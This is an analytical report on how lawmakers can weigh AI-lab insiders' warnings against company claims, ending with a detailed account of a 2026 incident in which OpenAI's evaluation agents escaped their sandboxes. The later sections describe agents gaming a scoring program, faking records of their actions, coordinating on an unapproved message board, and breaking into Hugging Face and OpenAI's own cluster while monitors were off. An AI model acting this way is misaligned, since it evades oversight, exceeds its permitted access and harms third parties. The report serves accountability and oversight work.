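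Employees who stay silent may still agree with a dissenter, as the response to Coxon's resignation shows. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob* that colleagues at Anthropic called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", and that the company's alignment lead put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. A legislator who took the lack of resignations at Anthropic in August as a sign of confidence would have been wrong about these people. These statements do not show what the thousands of employees who did not comment think.

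John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July statement because it "helps establish common knowledge" that labs may need ways to coordinate. A lack of common knowledge may explain some of the earlier silence, since people who privately share a worry can each assume they are in a small minority and not mention it.

Lawmakers could learn more by choosing whom to ask than by waiting for employees to come forward. Suppose a committee obtained a list of everyone on a lab's model-testing team and confidentially questioned ten of them, picked at random. If a third of a large team thought the tests inadequate and would say so when asked, the chance that none of the ten would say so is (2/3)^10, or about 2%. Ten reassuring answers would therefore be evidence that this concern was not widespread, whereas the silence of ten people who never wrote to the committee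 is almost no evidence of that. The method depends on honest answers, so the lab must not be able to find out who said what.

### The letter that nearly everyone signed

In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with Altman against the board. The board dismissed him on 17 November, saying only that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed. Altman returned within days, and directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, as Warren and Trahan noted in a letter to him the next summer.

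More insiders signed this letter than have publicly dissented since, but that doesn't settle who was right, because the signatories stood to lose a great deal of money. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. For many employees, the sale was the first chance to turn most of their pay into cash at close to that price.

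Financial interest does not fully explain why employees signed. One more signature among 700 hardly changed the odds of the sale going ahead, so an employee who cared only about money could have left it to others to sign. But refusing would have been conspicuous in a company where nearly everyone else had signed. Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that employees had been led to believe the company would collapse without him, and that many were afraid to oppose him. She had an interest in that explanation, since the alternative was that the staff had rejected her judgement.

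Many of the 700 employees no doubt sincerely wanted Altman back, and they may have been right that his removal would wreck the company. But they were poorly placed to judge whether he had misled the board, because they knew less about it than the handful of directors, who had not told them what he was supposed to have done.

Signing the letter was little evidence of trust in Altman. Ilya Sutskever signed it days after voting to dismiss him. Mira Murati also signed, and she later testified under oath that Altman told different people opposite things. Either could have changed their mind, or could have distrusted him and still preferred his return to the company's collapse.

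### Jobs at rivals, shares and publicity

In 2025, OpenAI raised the question of the dissenters' own interests by pointing out that some of the former employees behind the amicus brief worked at Anthropic. Markov was one of them, but he told Goldman that he had more to lose than to gain, because much of his savings was in OpenAI equity.

At least two more of the 20 seem to have moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. The list that akrolsmir copied in July 2026 includes a William Saunders and a Daniel M Ziegler at Anthropic, almost certainly the same men who signed the Right to Warn letter. Coxon had also gone from OpenAI to Anthropic before he resigned, and Nanda had worked at Anthropic before he joined Google DeepMind. That makes five of the 20 who work or have worked at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI.

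A job at a competitor gives someone a reason to make OpenAI look bad. Such a job could have motivated Saunders's testimony in September 2024 only if he expected it at the time. The moves to Anthropic also suggest that the dissenters do not oppose frontier AI altogether, since Anthropic builds it too. Coxon gave his latest employer no advantage, writing of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly".

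Dissenters can also earn a living from their warnings. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, which depends on people taking its forecasts seriously. That gives him a reason to attract attention but also to be accurate, because his predictions have dates and readers can compare them with what happens. Sarah Wynn-Williams had a more direct interest when she testified against Meta in April 2025, the month after her memoir about the company, *Careless People*, came out. At Meta's request, an arbitrator had barred her from promoting the book, so a Senate hearing could bring it publicity she could not seek herself.

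A New York City Council bill that Chen described before the October hearing would give whistleblowers a new incentive, a share of the fines that AI companies pay. If it passes, a company could say that any New York witness was hoping for a payout.

Personal feeling is harder to measure than money. Gioino reported that Turner told the council, "I felt ashamed of Demis and of working at Google." Such shame could lead a person to judge former colleagues harshly, or it could just as easily be a reasonable response to what they did. The council knew about Turner's feelings but not about those of the policy director Google sent.

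### Beliefs that came before the job

Some critics think the dissenters' convictions distort their testimony more than any salary could. After Coxon resigned, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, described him as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had made up his mind before joining the industry and went public with the help of an organised network. Goertzel rejected the story that Coxon was a programmer who became alarmed by his own work.

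The network he meant is effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with limited money and time. It has funded much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI. Toner once worked for Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to the movement, and several organisations that employ or promote former lab staff have taken money from similar sources. Goertzel also has a stake, because he leads a project that aims to build AGI.

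Coxon told readers, "This is not a marketing stunt," and Goertzel partly accepted this, granting that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. The timing of the resignation supports Coxon's claim, since someone planning purely for effect could have waited two months, collected his equity and then published the same seven posts.

Goertzel's wider point still deserves weight, and some dissenters have said something similar about themselves. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in the *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* that they joined OpenAI to ensure that its powerful systems were safe. People who take a job for that reason already believe the systems could be dangerous. Their later forecasts of catastrophe may therefore reflect the beliefs they arrived with more than anything they learned at the company.

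Both men joined OpenAI willing to help it build advanced AI and left because they no longer trusted it to do so responsibly. Their earlier beliefs about extinction cannot fully explain that loss of trust, so something at OpenAI probably contributed to it. A legislator could ask such a witness what they believed when they joined and when they left, and which events changed their mind.

Shared beliefs also make the dissenters' forecasts less independent of one another. This is much less of a problem for their observations, such as who could copy GPT-4, because even friends who share a mistaken theory about the future are unlikely to share a mistaken memory.

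The companies share some of these ties. Anthropic's early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest funders of the same safety research. Altman once described the worst case for AI as "lights out for all of us", a remark that Saunders and Kokotajlo quoted back at him. A critic who discounts a warning because of where its author's ideas came from would also have to discount much of what the labs' leaders have said.

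### Insiders who take the other side

A few lab employees publicly asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. The petition *Open Letter* has 228 signatures, a few of them duplicates, mostly from start-up founders, investors and academics. Five signatories gave a frontier lab as their employer: Lukasz Kaiser of OpenAI, who helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models; Kostas Tsiampouris, Michael Paskett and Jianfeng Chi of Meta; and Matthew Persons of Google. They endorsed its argument that the bill would stifle open-source AI and discourage investment and small businesses in California.

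Yann LeCun signed as a professor at New York University, although he was also Meta's chief AI scientist at the time. Readers could have mistaken him for someone with no connection to the companies fighting the bill. Including him, four people from Meta signed this list opposing the bill, while three Meta employees had supported it in the staff statement.

At least 37 current employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta signed in support of the bill, and only six signed against it. Neither this ratio nor the silence of everyone else is a reliable measure of what employees thought overall. Those who agreed with their employer had little reason to sign anything because the company's paid lobbyists were already making the case, while those who disagreed had no other way to be heard. The six opponents risked nothing at work by signing, except perhaps annoying colleagues who supported the bill.

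Most of the disagreement over SB 1047 was about policy. Kaiser and the others did not dispute any of the events Saunders and Kokotajlo described.

LeCun disagrees more fundamentally, having argued for years that fears of AI wiping out humanity are unfounded and that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. He has since left Meta to found a company pursuing a different approach, so he now gains if investors share his doubts about language models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and left Google more than a decade ago, has also dismissed extinction fears and opposed SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, by contrast, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. All three have had long careers in the field and senior posts at large AI companies, but they do not all make the same forecast.

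Former employees who think the risks are exaggerated rarely make news the way alarmed ones do. Coxon's posts drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024, by paddo's count. An engineer who leaves a lab satisfied with its safety work has no comparable story, and a committee is unlikely to invite them unless it is looking for someone who disagrees with its other witnesses.

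## How the claims of insiders and companies have held up

By December 2026, enough time had passed to check some of what insiders and companies had told lawmakers, judges and the public. The ten statements below are not a random sample.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Kind of claim | Later evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders, September 2024 | Hundreds of OpenAI engineers could at times have stolen GPT-4 | Observation | Other security failures at OpenAI, but no access records | Untestable so far |
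| Saunders, September 2024 | A new OpenAI model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat | Second-hand observation | OpenAI's own risk rating agrees | Confirmed |
| Saunders, September 2024 | Someone could plausibly build artificial general intelligence (AGI) in as little as three years | Forecast | The three years end in September 2027 | Untestable so far |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, June 2024 | There was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027 | Forecast | He later moved his estimate to around 2030 | Mixed: he revised it |
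| Kokotajlo and co-authors, April 2025 | AI agents would score 85% on a standard programming test by mid-2025 | Forecast | The best models scored about 75% that August | Contradicted |
| Twelve former OpenAI employees, April 2025 | OpenAI's restructuring would end its nonprofit's control | Forecast | OpenAI changed the plan | Mixed |
| Sam Altman, May 2023 | OpenAI had strict internal security controls | Observation | A hacker had entered its messaging system earlier that year | Mixed |
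| OpenAI, July 2023 | It would give a safety effort 20% of the computing power it had secured | Promise | The team reportedly never received it | Contradicted |
| Jason Kwon of OpenAI, August 2024 | SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California | Forecast | The bill never took effect, and leading labs stayed under a weaker law | Untestable |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Its nonprofit was not going anywhere and would become stronger | Promise | The nonprofit kept formal control but gave up some of its claim on profits | Mixed |

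The totals depend on which statements are included. For example, adding Kokotajlo's report that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval would give the insiders another confirmed claim, since Warren and Trahan noted that Microsoft first denied the report and then reversed its denial. The table therefore cannot show how often either side is right in general.

### Security and biological risk

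Nobody has published the access records that could settle Saunders's claim about GPT-4. Later reports make it more believable but don't confirm it. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times story. In 2026, security researchers told the Times they had found flaws exposing staff messages and internal source code. OpenAI did not take their reports seriously at first, according to 杨's Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026).

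But an outsider reading messages is a different failure from an engineer copying a model. The flaws found in 2026 are also weak evidence of what OpenAI's controls were like when Saunders worked there.

The hack is more awkward for Altman. OpenAI's executives told employees about it in April 2023 but did not tell the public. The next month, Altman assured the Senate that the company had strict controls. The hacker never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI, so Altman may have been right that the models were well protected. If senators had known about the hack, they could have asked him whether the company's other systems were protected as well as its models.

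What Saunders told the senators about biological threats was accurate, but OpenAI had already published it. The system card for o1, a document describing the model's risks, came out five days before the hearing. It rated the biological risk as medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat.

Saunders's warning about novices was a better test of his judgement. In July 2025, ten months after the hearing, OpenAI began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" risk in biology, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. The company said it was taking a precaution and had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, but it could no longer rule out the danger that Saunders had described as still to come. He had also said that OpenAI was not ready for it. The company added safeguards before the release, but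 outsiders cannot easily tell how well they work.

### Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

The three-year period Saunders gave ends in September 2027. AI systems do far more programming now than when he testified, but programming alone would not meet his definition of AGI.

Kokotajlo gave numbers and dates, which makes his mistakes easier to find. In a June 2024 New York Times interview, he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%. In April 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By November 2025 his forecast was "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty.

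The short-range forecasts in AI 2027 also overestimated the pace of progress. AI 2027 predicted that AI agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. The best published scores that August were about 75%. When Kokotajlo's organisation graded the scenario's forecasts for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as predicted.

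These errors do not make him a poor forecaster. He was right that AI agents would improve quickly, and few company executives have published forecasts precise enough to grade. One outcome also can't prove a 50% forecast wrong. A fair test would take many events he gave a 50% chance and check whether about half happened. He also revised his forecast before most of the progress of 2026, so his original date may still prove closer than the later one.

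The size of the revision matters more to a lawmaker than its direction. Within a year and a half, one of the best-informed former insiders moved his central estimate of when AGI will arrive by about three years. A law that makes sense only if AGI arrives in a particular year would be unwise, whichever forecast it relied on.

### The nonprofit's control of OpenAI

The twelve former employees were correct that OpenAI intended to end the nonprofit's control when they offered their brief in April 2025. The loss of control they predicted did not happen in that form, because OpenAI dropped this part of the plan in May. Their warning may have helped prevent it, so it would be unfair to call the prediction a plain failure. But other critics and two attorneys general were pressing for the same change, so calling it a success would be too generous.

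Under the October 2025 arrangement, the nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general also required that the nonprofit's safety committee be able to halt a model's release. On paper, the nonprofit keeps the power that the former employees most wanted to preserve. It is uncertain how strong that power is in practice, because most of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began.

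OpenAI's assurance that the nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" was literally true. Whether the nonprofit also became stronger, as the company promised, depends on the measure. It received a stake of about 26%, which was worth around $200 billion by the trial in 2026. But the old structure capped investors' profits and would have given the nonprofit everything above the cap, while the new shares have no cap. The nonprofit may gain from the change if OpenAI's profits are moderate, but its share will probably be much smaller than before if OpenAI makes the enormous profits that AGI might bring.

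### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which Saunders worked on, and said that over four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to the problem the team was working on. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that amount and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI closed the team that year.

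The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, not of whatever it acquired later. If the company had 100 units then and 1,000 units three years later, the promise would cover 20 units, or 2% of the later total. A growing company could have kept such a promise with a fairly small share of its computing power.

OpenAI could argue that the four years in its 2023 promise run until July 2027 and that other teams' safety work should count. To support that, it would need to publish how much computing power those teams use. It has said it is putting "significantly more" into monitoring its models, but that claim is no easier to check than the 2023 promise.

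### Whether regulation drove developers from California

Kwon's warning about SB 1047 cannot be tested directly because Newsom vetoed the bill. The nearest substitute is SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. OpenAI was still in San Francisco eight months later, when Casar (2026) addressed a letter to its office there. Anthropic has also stayed in the city.

This is weak evidence against Kwon. SB 53 does not require the yearly outside audits that SB 1047 would have, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation, while SB 1047 could have fined a company a percentage of what it spent on computing. A lab that tolerates SB 53 might still have left over SB 1047. A list of labs that stayed also leaves out founders who chose to start a company in another state. But the labs' decision to stay fits Saunders and Kokotajlo's 2024 argument that companies could not escape SB 1047 by moving.

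### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face provides a more detailed test than any of the ten statements, because employees had already warned about poor monitoring and OpenAI later published a long account of what went wrong.

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit flaws in software. In the test, an AI agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards used in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. The agents could not browse the internet, but they could install software packages from a server OpenAI ran.

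They got out through that server. OpenAI's technical report and the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describe the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another on the package server during training, and reached the internet | By late May, an internal team had seen an agent use the message board and the internet |
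| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the server | An alert led staff to the message board, and they let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff found the intrusion, took the server offline and blocked the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Built a new message board and got back onto the internet | OpenAI had restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
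| 13–19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own network and took control of a research cluster | An alert on 19 July led to an investigation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, told the company and went public |

Hugging Face had announced an intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

Many agents had tasks they could not solve. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents looked for ways to cheat rather than give up.

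*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that around 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, the AI testing organisation, and Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

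Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to generate the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read about ExploitGym and believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flag. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

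Kokotajlo told the New York City Council that October that OpenAI took days to discover the attack, and the investigation confirms this. His statement that the agents coordinated in secret needs qualification. The agents did use a channel that OpenAI had not approved, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained faked records of their actions. But Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the concealment was aimed at the scoring program, and the faked records the investigators found were small experiments that were easy to spot.

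### What two employees had told executives

Months before the attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. New York Times reporters saw the messages, according to the story republished by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the part of the story in which the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

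OpenAI's account supports what the employees said about monitoring. By July, the company had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flagged dangerous plans. It used them on much of its training and on most of its staff's coding agents, but acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI published this on 26 August, a month before the emails became public, so it was not simply conceding a point the press had already made. Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures had also told Reuters that models under evaluation run on a system the company does not monitor by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

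OpenAI had a good reason to remove some safeguards, since testers cannot measure how well a model attacks if it refuses to attack anything. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because someone can watch a test without interfering with it. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all evaluations in which its most capable models use tools, so monitoring was evidently compatible with this kind of testing.

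It is less clear whether acting on the emails would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Constantin reported that, in late October, OpenAI said the monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay. These estimates may be generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it had learned from the incident. Better monitoring would also have helped only if someone had been willing to stop the test, and after the alert of 27 June, staff found out about the message board but decided that the test could go on.

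The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so the executives' concern about release dates may not have applied to it. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. It is unclear from the published parts of the emails which models or tests the employees had in mind, so they may have been warning about a general habit rather than this evaluation.

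The Press Herald reported that employees had already complained about release dates in 2024, when OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o. Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* takes its title from one insider's verdict. These accounts and the 2026 emails support Saunders's testimony that OpenAI repeatedly put release dates ahead of rigorous testing, but they don't show how often the company delayed a product for safety.

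After the Times published its story, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also said the company needed to improve faster. In 杨's summary, Pusateri does not dispute that the emails existed or that executives replied as the employees described.

All the public accounts of the emails go back to the Times. Twenty House Democrats repeated the story in their October letter, but they cited the newspaper, so their letter is not a second source. The confirmation comes from OpenAI's separate admission about its monitors.

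### What OpenAI left out of its reply to Congress

Congress learned about the emails from the press. According to the House Democrats, OpenAI's 31 August reply to Representative Greg Casar's questions about the incident did not mention the emails.

OpenAI may not have given a false answer. Casar wrote again on 2 September, listing the questions he thought the company had failed to answer. They covered how many times its models had reached the internet without permission, reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests, and the risk level OpenAI had assigned to the models. None was about whether employees had warned executives.

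The omission changed how the incident looked. The emails show that OpenAI's top executives had reason to worry about monitoring, even if nobody had told them about the message board. The company's published account described a communication problem, saying that one team had seen the message board in May but that the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. A lawmaker reading that account might conclude that the top executives had no reason to worry about monitoring.

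Senator Josh Hawley, who opened a separate inquiry, went further in a letter quoted in International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026). He accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and letting the tests continue anyway. The accusation is fair to the extent that staff made such a decision on 27 June. It is less clear that the leaders who approved the restart in July knew about the behavior, and Hawley himself wrote that they restarted the tests "without understanding what the agents were doing". Internal messages from those ten days would show who knew what.

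### What the outside investigation could not settle

The investigation by METR and Redwood did not test the employees' warnings. OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The scope did not include the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its plans to fix them or its handling of the early signs. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They could not examine the first message boards in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

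The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied on AI agents for much of the reading. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators warned that the agents had made mistakes and probably influenced their impressions. They could not query the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

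OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It let the investigators quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word, although their private report to the company contained more than a hundred. They paraphrased others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the text notes it.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argued that nobody should call such a report independent, since OpenAI could cut passages and decide whether to invite the investigators again. Another pointed out that OpenAI had let them return twice when their first data proved incomplete. Both observations are accurate. The investigators wrote that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this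 had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. This admission is more credible because it weakens their own report. They still stood by their conclusions.

There is a trustworthy account of what the agents did, but almost no outside evidence about what OpenAI's managers did. Casar complained that six days of supervised access for investigators OpenAI had chosen was no substitute for releasing the logs.

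### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Since autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have let some outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer periods. These evaluators could check disputed claims while the evidence is fresh, without relying on an employee's memory or a company's press office.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October, that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope it has agreed with OpenAI.

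| | METR at Anthropic | The four groups at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope |
| Can the company block a report? | No | The groups publish independently |
| What can the company withhold? | Narrow redactions | Confidential information |
| Can the company ask for a delay? | Not mentioned in the announced terms | Yes |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR does, and more limited rights to publish.

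An embedded evaluator could quickly check a claim like the two employees' warning. Suppose a lab says that it monitors all its tests, while an employee says that one in twenty runs without a monitor. The evaluator could pick 60 recent tests at random and look for their monitoring records. If the employee is right, the chance that at least one of the 60 lacks a record is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If all 60 have records, the employee is probably wrong about the rate, and the company has a much better defence than a spokesperson's denial. The evaluator would have to choose the tests, since the company could leave out unmonitored ones.

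Evaluators could also settle some older questions. If OpenAI still has its access records, they might show whether Saunders was right about GPT-4. Accounting records could show how much computing power safety teams receive. Forecasts would remain as uncertain as before, but evaluators could say whether a lab's unpublished results make an early date for AGI more likely.

How much the public learns depends on the agreed scope and on what counts as confidential. A company could fairly remove a description of how its monitors work, because an attacker might use it, but it would be much harder to justify removing the number of tests that ran without monitors. If the contract lets a company treat both as confidential, readers may not be able to tell which kind of fact is missing. A statement like the one on the first page of the METR and Redwood report helps, because it makes the evaluators say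 whether anything important was removed. Delays also matter, because a finding about an unmonitored test is most useful before the model is released.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot ask them to leave. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it, and it can publish what it finds but cannot make Anthropic stop a test.

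Evaluators will still need employees to tell them where to look. The two people who emailed OpenAI's executives were worried about how the company monitored its newest models, and a tip like that could show an evaluator with a thousand test records where to start. Employees who want to pass on such tips have little legal protection, and OpenAI's dismissal of METR's technical contact in October may make others hesitate. Labs could reduce this problem by stating in their contracts with evaluators that any employee may speak privately to the evaluators about subjects the evaluation covers, and will never be dismissed for doing so.
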